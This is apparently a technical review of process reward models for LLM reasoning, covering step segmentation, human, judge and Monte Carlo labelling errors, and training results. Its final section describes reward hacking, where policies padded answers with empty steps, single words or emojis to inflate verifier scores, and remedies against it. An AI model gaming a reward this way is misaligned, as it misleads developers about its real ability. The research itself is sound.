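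Their second experiment had a clearer outcome measure. Four PRMs each picked 1,000 solutions from a pool of 59,000 by averaging the step scores in the chain of thought, and the team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection. On MATH-500, the model scored 77.0% when trained on the selection from Qwen's larger PRM, 73.2% with Qwen's smaller one, 71.8% with Skywork's and 67.8% with Math-Shepherd's. A random selection gave 68.4% and a human-curated one 78.8%, so the weaker PRMs were little or no better than chance. Qwen's larger PRM did only slightly better, at 77.8%, when it scored just the final responses, which are tidier than the chains of thought.

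### Does training on long chains of thought help?

Both teams then trained PRMs on long chains of thought. Yang and colleagues used their two rules to label the steps of self-correcting solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, this PRM picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. Its lead over the average of the others grew with the amount of reflection in the solutions, from 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K to 8.0 on AIME 2024. The problems also got harder and the solutions got longer, so reflection may not be the only cause.

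The team also compared these labels with first-error labels on the same solutions. With 64 candidates on MATH-500, the full labels gave 79.2% and the truncated ones 78.0%. When the team added solutions to the truncated set to equalise the number of labels, the truncated labels also gave 79.2%. The benefit on MATH-500 therefore seems to have come from getting more labels out of each solution, rather than from anything special about the labels after an error. On AIME 2024, the full labels still led by two problems out of 30.

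Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of cutting long chains of thought into steps, at blank lines and at words that signal reflection. For each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, PRMs chose among ten solutions, at most two of them correct. Changing the cutting rule changed each PRM's score by no more than one problem. With cuts at reflection words, their own PRM chose a correct solution for 16 problems and Qwen's for 11, so on this small test, what a PRM had learned to count as correct mattered more than where the cuts fell.

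Zou and colleagues also used a PRM in reinforcement learning. To label each step of a chain of thought, they combined three scores: its similarity to the matching step of the final response, a strong model's (such as GPT-4o's) judgement of its logic, and its continuity with the previous step. They then added their PRM's score to a rule-based reward in GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached 94.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 89.6% using the rule-based reward alone, and 54.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.2%.

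This result counts against the view that PRMs can't help with long chains of thought, although the policy was about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1. The result doesn't settle what a step is. The similarity score assumes that the chain of thought and the final response have the same number of steps, which is rarely true when the chain is full of restarts. An abandoned attempt also gets a lower score because it doesn't resemble the final answer, and the judge's score can only partly make up for that.

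### A case where no definition worked

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues report a broader failure. They wanted models to answer a question only when the given facts were sufficient. They generated two sets of puzzles, one about food prices that follow from chains of linear equations and one about chains of logical implications, and altered the facts in about half the puzzles so that no valid derivation existed. On the price puzzles, all three models trained with ordinary GRPO, which had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, ended up answering "Unknown" every time, which was right in exactly half the cases.

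Step rewards looked like a natural remedy, and the team tried many versions:

- **Cuts:** sentences, line breaks, or tags around each step.
- **Sources of reward:** a language model as judge, a program that matched intermediate values against the known ones, or heuristics based on the model's uncertainty.
- **Use of the reward:** separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer, or a weighted mix of the two for the reasoning.

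None gave a useful training signal for any of the three models on either set of puzzles. The team added that even a plausible reward was specific to one type of puzzle.

The price puzzles should have been a favourable case. Each tagged step had to state one price, which a program could check against the true value, so the boundaries were clear and the check involved no learned model. Vague boundaries alone therefore can't explain the failure. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of responses did work, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these puzzles from 50.0% to 99.3%. This suggests that the models mainly lacked examples of success to learn from.

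The account of the failed attempts is short and has no accuracy figures or training curves. The models were small and could hardly ever complete the long derivations the puzzles needed. These failures are evidence that step rewards are difficult to design even for well-defined problems, but they are weak evidence about a large model that already solves some of its training questions.

### Rewards without boundaries, and better boundaries

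If nobody can agree on the steps, one option is to score every token. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, derive token scores from the policy itself. An earlier method, PRIME, trains a separate model for this. Wu and colleagues compare the policy with a copy from before training, and add up the differences as far as token t:

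$$\tilde R_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j)}$$

Here a_j is a token, s_j is the text before it, π_θ is the current policy, π_ref is the earlier copy and β is a scaling constant. A token that training has made twice as likely adds about 0.69β. The method then subtracts the average total at the same token position across all responses in the group, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage. Wu and colleagues report 12.9% higher test accuracy than with GRPO.

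Scoring each token removes the need to cut the text into steps, but a similar problem arises when the method compares responses at the same token position. At token 400, one response may be halfway through a calculation while another is checking its answer. The score also measures how far training has moved the policy towards writing a token, not whether the sentence is true. If training has made a mistaken habit more likely, that habit scores well, and the outcome reward has to correct it.

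Learned segmentation still divides the reasoning into steps, but a model places the boundaries. Yang and colleagues removed the line breaks from about 2,000 solutions, had language models divide the text by meaning, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning with those divisions. Its solutions averaged about 7 steps on GSM8K and 26 on AIME 2024. The steps are more coherent than paragraphs but long, at roughly 340 to 500 tokens each. A step that size can easily contain a guess, a mistake and a repair. DeltaBench's sections have the same drawback, and its annotators had to note where in a faulty section the first error occurred.

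An agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as search engines, produces work that its actions already divide into steps. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models to answer medical questions using steps that each consist of some reasoning followed by a search or an answer. A judge scores each step against the parts of a rubric that apply at that point, and the algorithm compares the step with others taken in similar situations with similar evidence. A search has a clear beginning and end, and it is easier to judge whether a search was sensible than whether part of a thought was correct.

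The method still needs a rubric for each field and a rule for deciding which situations are similar. It also gives one score to all the reasoning before an action, however long. A model that works through a proof without tools would get a single score at the end, much like an outcome reward.

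## Where do step labels come from, and how often are they wrong?

DeepSeek's second objection to PRMs was that good step labels are hard to get from either models or people. Published measurements support much of this. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics often disagree about where a hard solution first goes wrong, and language models used as judges miss many errors on hard problems. Monte Carlo estimation, the usual automated method, also does worst on hard problems, because it measures a model's chance of reaching the right answer rather than whether a step is correct.

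### Human labels

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, the dataset behind OpenAI's 2023 comparison. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, then removed quality-control items and steps that labelers couldn't complete. That left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution.

Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A neutral step met the first three conditions but didn't move the solution forward, and every other step was negative. Having a neutral label let OpenAI decide later how to treat neutral steps, and counting them as positive worked best in its tests. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because OpenAI didn't want to steer them towards one way of solving the problem.

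For about the first 5% of the labels, OpenAI's labelers judged several alternative versions of each step, and they spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. For the rest, OpenAI generated whole solutions and had labelers stop at the first negative step. It mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from its current PRM, since each of these contained a mistake that the PRM had missed. It did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM standing in for the human labelers, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this kind of selection. Selecting solutions this way also skewed the dataset toward wrong answers. Only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

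To join the main phase, labelers had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. OpenAI then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed labelers whose quality fell too far. The 75% bar was the minimum for new labelers and doesn't measure how often two labelers agreed with each other.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a better measure of disagreement. Qwen's team built it from 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and had passed an exam. They only had to find the first error or say there was none, but they still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions.

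Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth to get three matching answers. It discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. The table covers the remaining solutions.

| Problem set | First three experts agreed: solutions with an error | First three experts agreed: solutions without an error | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
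|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts found it much easier to recognise a sound solution than to agree on where a faulty one first went wrong. For the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the published shares imply that about one vote in five went against the final label. Experts must have disagreed more about the solutions that the team discarded.

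The last column shows why step labels are still attractive. More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with the right answer contained a flawed step, and a rule-based reward would have given all of them full marks. Part of that figure reflects ProcessBench's strict standard, which counts missing conditions and justifications as errors, along with false statements.

*LSR-Ben* (2026) applies a similar procedure to science and logic problems. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees labeled each solution, and when they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons before deciding again. The discard rate was about 15%, half that of ProcessBench. Such discussion tends to move people toward agreement, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more accurate.

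These procedures would be hard to scale up. Labelling PRM800K's 75,000 solutions to ProcessBench's standard would take at least 225,000 expert readings. A developer would also need new labels as its policy began to produce different solutions.

### A language model as judge

LLM-as-a-judge replaces the human reader with a prompted model, which needs no reference answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a problem and a solution with numbered paragraphs. They prompted it to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error and explain it.

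ProcessBench measures how often such a judge identifies the exact first wrong step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts an error-free one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found the first error in only 36.6% of faulty solutions but accepted 90.9% of error-free ones, for an F1 of 52.2. Its average F1 over the four problem sets was 61.2. The model's labels are therefore too lenient, especially on hard problems, where many wrong steps would enter the training data labeled as correct.

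Judges that reason at length before answering did better. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model less than half the size of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. A generative PRM is a verifier trained to work in a similar way. It writes out an analysis of each step before giving its verdict, which takes more computation per step than producing a score directly.

In this January 2025 comparison, o1-mini had the highest score, and the best PRM, Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter model, reached 78.3. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these scores probably understate how well a judge can now label steps. ProcessBench also leaves out solutions that experts couldn't agree on, so a high score is little evidence that a model can label the most disputable steps correctly.

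### Monte Carlo estimation

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps with neither human annotators nor a judge. It needs only questions with known answers:

1. Sample a solution and cut it into steps.
2. After each step, have a model, called the completer, finish the solution k times from that point.
3. Count how many of the completions reach the known answer.

The estimate for step t is

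$$\hat c_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{completion } i \text{ gives the known answer}\big]$$

The soft label is this share itself. The hard label is usually 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

The earlier algebra solution wrongly reaches 2x = 2 at step 3. Suppose seven of eight completions continue from there to x = 1, while one goes back to the original equation and finds the correct answer, x = 7. The soft label for step 3 is 0.125, which is suitably low, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step counts as correct.

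Labels made this way can still be useful. *Math-Shepherd* used its PRM's step scores as rewards in Proximal Policy Optimization and raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. That model was much weaker than the reasoning models of 2025.

### How often eight completions give the wrong label

If each completion from a step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

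$$P(\text{marked correct}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a problem is so hard that the completer reaches the correct answer from a sound step only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step is then labeled wrong. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the step is then labeled correct.

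| Step | Success rate of completions | Mislabelled with 8 completions | Mislabelled with 16 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step in a hard problem | 10% | 43% | 19% |
| Wrong step with a fair chance of recovery | 20% | 83% | 97% |

With twice as many completions, more sound steps pass, but so do more wrong ones. A stricter threshold has the opposite effect. If at least two of eight completions must succeed, the wrong step passes only 50% of the time, but the sound step fails 81% of the time.

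No threshold can label both steps in this example correctly, because the wrong step is more likely to lead to the right answer than the sound one. Even with unlimited completions, the soft labels would converge to 0.2 for the wrong step and 0.1 for the sound one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels, which suit a value model.

The labels also depend on how strong the completer is. Suppose a step is labeled wrong when all eight completions from it fail. A strong completer that succeeds from a correct step half the time will lead to that step being mislabeled only 0.4% of the time. With a weak completer that succeeds 5% of the time, the figure is 66%. But a strong completer is also better at recovering from mistakes, so more wrong steps will be labeled correct.

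Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found both kinds of error when they compared Monte Carlo labels, made with four small completers and eight completions per step, with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved. For the stronger of the two completers they plotted in detail, a Qwen mathematics model, labels that placed the first error too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solved, as expected from a model that can repair mistakes. Even when the labels correctly marked a solution as containing an error, they often placed the error one or more steps too late.

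Labelling every step also takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. OmegaPRM, a method published by Google researchers in 2024, reduces the number with a binary search for the first error. It tests the middle of the solution first. If any completion from there reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16, or 32 completions instead of 128. However, one misleading result at the midpoint sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

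### Qwen's comparison of the three sources

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen began with Monte Carlo labels. They gathered about 500,000 questions with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight completions from every step. They then used the PRMs trained on these labels to choose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2%, compared with 65.5% for the PRM trained on hard labels, 64.4% for the one trained on soft labels, and 64.9% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The PRM800K model was much better at finding errors, however, with a ProcessBench F1 of 56.5 against 40.2 for both Monte Carlo PRMs.

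The team then compared the three sources of labels more closely. The two Omni-MATH columns give the accuracies used to calculate the F1 score on the hardest problem set.

| Labels used to train the PRM | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |
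| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| LLM-as-a-judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the judge and Monte Carlo estimation on Qwen's data, because both labelled the same solutions. The Monte Carlo PRM rejected almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, as would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems were labelled wrong in its training data. On GSM8K, where a completer nearly always succeeds from a correct step, the same PRM had the best F1 of the four, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge. Monte Carlo labels therefore work best on problems that a strong model has little need to train on.

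The human labels in PRM800K covered only MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on them did best on both olympiad-level sets. PRM800K's solutions also differ from those in Qwen's data, so the labels may not account for the whole advantage. Even this PRM found the first error in fewer than a third of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions.

### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Qwen's remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and Monte Carlo estimation locate the first error at the same step. This cut the 860,000 samples to about 350,000. A PRM trained on the filtered set scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, almost the same as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

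The gain was much larger when the team started with three million samples and kept half. With hard labels, F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5, while with soft labels it rose only to 49.3. Before filtering, the two kinds of label performed equally well, perhaps because errors in the labels hid the difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels make correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart, because many correct steps get a value below 1. Soft labels are also imprecise, because one based on eight completions has a standard deviation of about 0.18 when the true success rate is 50%.

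The team also tested stricter thresholds for hard labels on the unfiltered data. Requiring two successful completions instead of one did not change the ProcessBench score. The score then fell steadily as the requirement rose, reaching 29.5 when all eight had to succeed. Rejecting sound steps seems to have lowered the score more than accepting wrong ones.

Qwen's released PRMs use hard labels and consensus filtering. They scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, both well above the 61.2 of the judge that helped filter their data. This is possible because the judge and the completer tend to make different mistakes, so a label they agree on is more reliable than one from either alone. However, the filter probably removes hard problems most often, since both methods are weakest there.

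### Why best-of-N hid the problem

Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the label sources in almost the opposite order from ProcessBench. On Qwen's own data, Monte Carlo labels did best, followed by the judge's labels and then human labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N being graded only on the final answer.

They sampled correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the candidates and had people check the reasoning. Flawed reasoning appeared in 5.1% of the correct answers on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A good PRM should give these solutions low scores, but in best-of-N that can make it reject a correct answer that a PRM that missed the flaws would keep.

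ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels found the error in 22.2% of these solutions, compared with 26.2% for the judge's labels and 38.2% for human labels. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found 3.8%, and Qwen's released PRMs found 53.9% and 58.1%. The averages weight each set equally, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH, but the Monte Carlo, judge and human labels rank in the same order on Omni-MATH alone.

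Developers had mostly tuned their PRMs to do well at best-of-N, and some had come to depend heavily on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues checked which step each PRM scored lowest, because that score largely determines a solution's rank when step scores are multiplied or the minimum is used. In four public PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in 42% to 55% of solutions, compared with about 18% for Qwen's released PRMs. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, so a randomly chosen step would be the last one roughly 11% to 20% of the time.

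Monte Carlo labels don't always lead to this pattern. Another group's PRM, trained with broadly the same method as *Math-Shepherd*, put its lowest score on the last step only 9% of the time. It still scored just 28.4 on ProcessBench, so a PRM can spread low scores across a solution without placing them on the steps that contain errors.

How Qwen combined the step scores also affected the disappointing early results. Qwen had multiplied them, but a Monte Carlo PRM's last score already reflects the whole solution. Using only that score raised the PRM trained on 860,000 samples from 65.9% to 66.7%, just above the majority vote. The PRM trained on human labels did slightly worse this way. Monte Carlo PRMs could therefore beat voting, but only when developers used them much like outcome reward models.

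Better labels didn't give Qwen's PRM a clear lead over an outcome reward model. Choosing among eight solutions, the 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 69.3%, and Qwen's outcome model of the same size averaged 68.9%. With 64 solutions and a somewhat different set of benchmarks, the outcome model scored higher, 60.5% to 59.2%. Using the PRM to guide search by picking the best of eight candidates for each next step gave 66.6% accuracy, about the same as the 66.5% from using the outcome model to choose among eight complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing the most clearly correct step may not be the best way to reach the answer, and that a value model might suit search better.

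### Correcting for the completer's ability

Ding and colleagues tried to clean up Monte Carlo labels without a stronger judge. They first measured how often the completer solves each question from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. They then made three changes:

- **Fewer solutions to label.** If the completer usually solves a question, its correct solutions go straight into the training data as error-free. Only solutions with wrong answers go through step-by-step labelling.
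- **Fewer hard questions.** The method drops questions on which the completer has low self-confidence, because its labels are least reliable there.
- **Softer labels near the error.** Since the estimated error is often a little late, the two steps before it receive soft labels instead of a full 1.

The soft labels also adjust for the completer's ability. Each label is the completer's success rate from that step divided by its self-confidence, which is how often it normally solves the question, and is capped at 1. Suppose two of eight completions succeed. If the completer normally solves the question 25% of the time, the step has done no harm and gets a 1. If it normally solves the question 90% of the time, the step has made success much less likely and gets about 0.28.

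With these changes, a PRM's ProcessBench F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1. A completer with 1.5 billion parameters could supply useful labels with 6% of the usual compute. After the team added labels from two more completers, for a total of 197,000 samples, its PRM did better than one trained on PRM800K. But much of the improvement comes from avoiding questions that are hard for the completer, so the method helps least on questions at the limit of a policy's ability.

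### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did without both step labels and known answers. They write a plus sign after each step that they assume to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step j is

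$$S(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after a step. For the algebra solution, suppose that the model gives a plus 0.9 after each of the first two steps and a minus 0.7 after the third. Placing the error at step 3 then scores about −0.57. If a plus after steps 3 and 4 has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, assuming no error at all scores −2.11, so step 3 is the better guess.

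The method trains a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score across several solutions. Scoring them together lets the model use earlier solutions as examples. But the score could be misleadingly high when every solution in the batch had the same label, so the team had to add a correction.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, F1 was 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The same model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when it judged each solution separately. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their process reward model may still be worse at locating errors than the best supervised ones.

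They argue that locating errors precisely may not matter much in practice, and their own best-of-8 tests offer some support. Their PRM averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, while the supervised PRMs ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM scored 60.4% and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%, so a better verifier had room to score higher. But these tests have the weakness Qwen identified, because they give full credit for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

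### Adding cheap outcome labels to a few step labels

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combined human step labels with much cheaper labels for whole solutions. Their PRM predicts two probabilities for each step: a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it fixes an existing error. The chance that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

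$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the reasoning so far has a 95% chance of being sound, and the next step has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05. The chance that the reasoning is sound falls to about 10%. If the following step has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.8, the chance rises to about 82%. This kind of PRM can therefore track a long chain of thought through a mistake and its correction. A label on the final answer can also train it on earlier steps, because the final probability depends on all the previous ones.

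The team used only 20% of PRM800K, along with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. Their 4-billion-parameter PRM scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 using step labels alone and 56.2 using outcome labels alone. Removing the repair probability lowered the score only to 64.5, which is unsurprising because ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the first error. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scores higher, but it was trained on far more labelled data.

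Gan and colleagues also tried their PRM in reinforcement learning. They used its scores only for questions where every response was wrong, because GRPO gets no training signal from those questions, and kept the rule-based reward for the rest. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO alone and 63.3% with Qwen's PRM. An ordinary PRM trained on human step labels and used the same way cancelled out the benefit of the rule-based reward. Accuracy was 59.0%, slightly below the policy's 59.2% before training.

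### Using only the first predicted error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept that step scores are noisy and use less of the information in them. Their method uses a PRM only when the final answer is wrong, and only to find the first step that scores below 0.8. The steps before that one form the good prefix. Of 3,000 wrong responses collected during training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the good prefix made up 34% of the response on average.

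A correct response gets a reward of 1. In a wrong response, the good prefix, meaning the steps before the first error, gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. The method then subtracts the group's average reward, weighted by the length of each prefix. If 4 of 16 responses are right and the good prefix covers 30% of each wrong one, the average is about 0.36. The correct responses then have an advantage of +0.64, the good prefixes +0.14 and the rest of each wrong response −0.36. In the algebra solution, training would now reinforce the two correct opening steps instead of penalizing them along with the faulty addition.

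When the entire prefix was rewarded, the policy learned to split its work into many small steps so that more of its text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues fixed this by not rewarding the last tokens of the prefix, excluding as many as there were in the question.

They used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM to find the errors. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 33.7% with GRPO to 35.4% for one 4-billion-parameter model, and from 36.6% to 38.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For another 4-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, it rose from 42.9% to 44.8%.

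In Qwen's own tests, the PRM correctly located the first error in only 68.0% of faulty MATH solutions and 55.2% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Placing the error too early penalises sound steps, and placing it too late rewards faulty ones. But the method never applies the PRM to responses with the right answer, so a false alarm can't take reward away from a correct solution.

Liu and colleagues also tested Zou and colleagues' method of adding the average step score to the rule-based reward. It did worse than GRPO on all three models, scoring 31.8%, 35.2% and 39.8%. Zou and colleagues had reported gains from it, but with a PRM trained on long chains of thought and a policy that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

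## How does a model in training exploit a learned step verifier?

A policy can exploit a learned step verifier, or process reward model (PRM), without any intent, by writing text that the PRM scores too highly. A response can earn an above-average reward because its reasoning is good or because the PRM overrates it. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces both kinds of response.

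Rare errors spread because training reinforces them over many updates. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a pointless remark that the PRM overrates, and each update raises the odds of such a response by 5%. After 100 updates about 12% of responses contain the remark, and after 200 about 95% do.

A good benchmark score gives limited assurance that a process reward model (PRM) will resist exploitation. Developers usually test a PRM on ordinary solutions, but training moves the model towards text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. Retraining the PRM on the new text is one defence, though it takes a lot of resources.

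Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while performance on the real task stalls and then falls. To support the word "inevitably", DeepSeek cites a 2022 paper on this effect, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that a larger reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 2022 paper gives good reason to expect trouble from a PRM, but it tested only preference reward models, which learn from comparisons between whole responses.

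### DeepSeek's own example

DeepSeek published one curve showing reward hacking, and it involves a helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward model's scores rose while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell.

To train this reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare two responses to each question four times, with their order randomised. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear preference, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't simply favour long ones. The reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, despite these precautions, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage.

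The curve is useful because it comes from DeepSeek's own work on reasoning models, but it is weak evidence about PRMs. The helpfulness model learned from questions that needed no reasoning, so its scores had little to do with programming skill from the start. A PRM for mathematics is at least meant to measure the skill the developer wants to improve.

### Rewards that grow with every step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one DeepSeek cites, provide more direct evidence in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with Proximal Policy Optimization. The reward was 5 points for a correct final answer, plus the PRM's score for each step. The PRM's training labels came from Monte Carlo estimation, with a 7-billion-parameter model generating eight completions per step.

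| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + PRM | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Correct answer + PRM, normalised scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Correct answer + PRM with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + PRM with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + PRM with both | 31.4% |

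Adding the PRM's raw scores cut the policy's accuracy by more than half. Its responses filled up with short, empty steps. In one response to a question about a number sequence, steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" scored between 0.93 and 0.98 without doing any mathematics. Later steps shrank to an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response earned 146.42 in total, far more than the 5 points for a correct answer. Every score was positive, so even a step the PRM rated as almost certainly bad added to the total.

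Adding up the step scores can give a longer solution a higher reward even when it contains a mistake. A correct solution with five steps, each scored 0.9, gets a reward of 4.5. A solution with nineteen steps scored 0.9 and one mistake scored 0.2 gets 17.3, almost four times as much, even though the PRM gave the mistake a low score. If the reward were the lowest step score instead, the correct solution would get 0.9 and the flawed one 0.2.

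If the scores are normalised, as in DeepSeek's 2024 comparison, a padding step raises the model's reward only if it scores above average. In Gao and colleagues' runs, normalising delayed the decline but did not prevent it. An early gain clearly does not guarantee a later one, although DeepSeek used a different algorithm, so its step rewards might have kept helping for longer.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. With p_k as the PRM's score for step k of K, the first, called Clip, sets a threshold η and pays

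$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step scored 0.95 adds nothing to the total reward, and a step scored 0.2 subtracts 0.7. Extra steps can never raise the total, so the model can improve it only by avoiding steps that score below 0.9.

The second remedy, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & k < K-1\\ p_k & k = K-1\\ 0 & k = K\end{cases}$$

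The algebra solution's scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.04 and 0.10 become rewards of 0.03, 0.91, 0.04 and 0. The algorithm credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, which explains the seemingly odd reward of 0.91 for the step just before the mistake. Those sums are 0.98, 0.95, 0.04 and 0, so every step except the last is credited with its own PRM score. Whatever the policy writes afterwards, the step rewards for a whole response can't add up to more than 1. The last step gets nothing from the PRM because the reward for the final answer covers it.

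Together, the two remedies beat the answer reward alone by 0.9 percentage points on the small model. They also helped five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on all three accuracy measures, except for one measure on one model. Training as a whole raised the MATH accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, only from 83.30% to 83.38% when it always chose its most likely next token. Preventing the exploit turned a large loss into a small gain. Two simpler fixes that other developers had used, a fixed penalty per step and averaging by length, could still favour repetitive solutions.

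### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also blame the sum. They point out that developers using a PRM for best-of-N usually rank solutions by the lowest step score, while standard reinforcement learning adds the scores together. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If w is the lowest-scoring of n steps, the return of step t, meaning the credit it receives for everything from that point on, is

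$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

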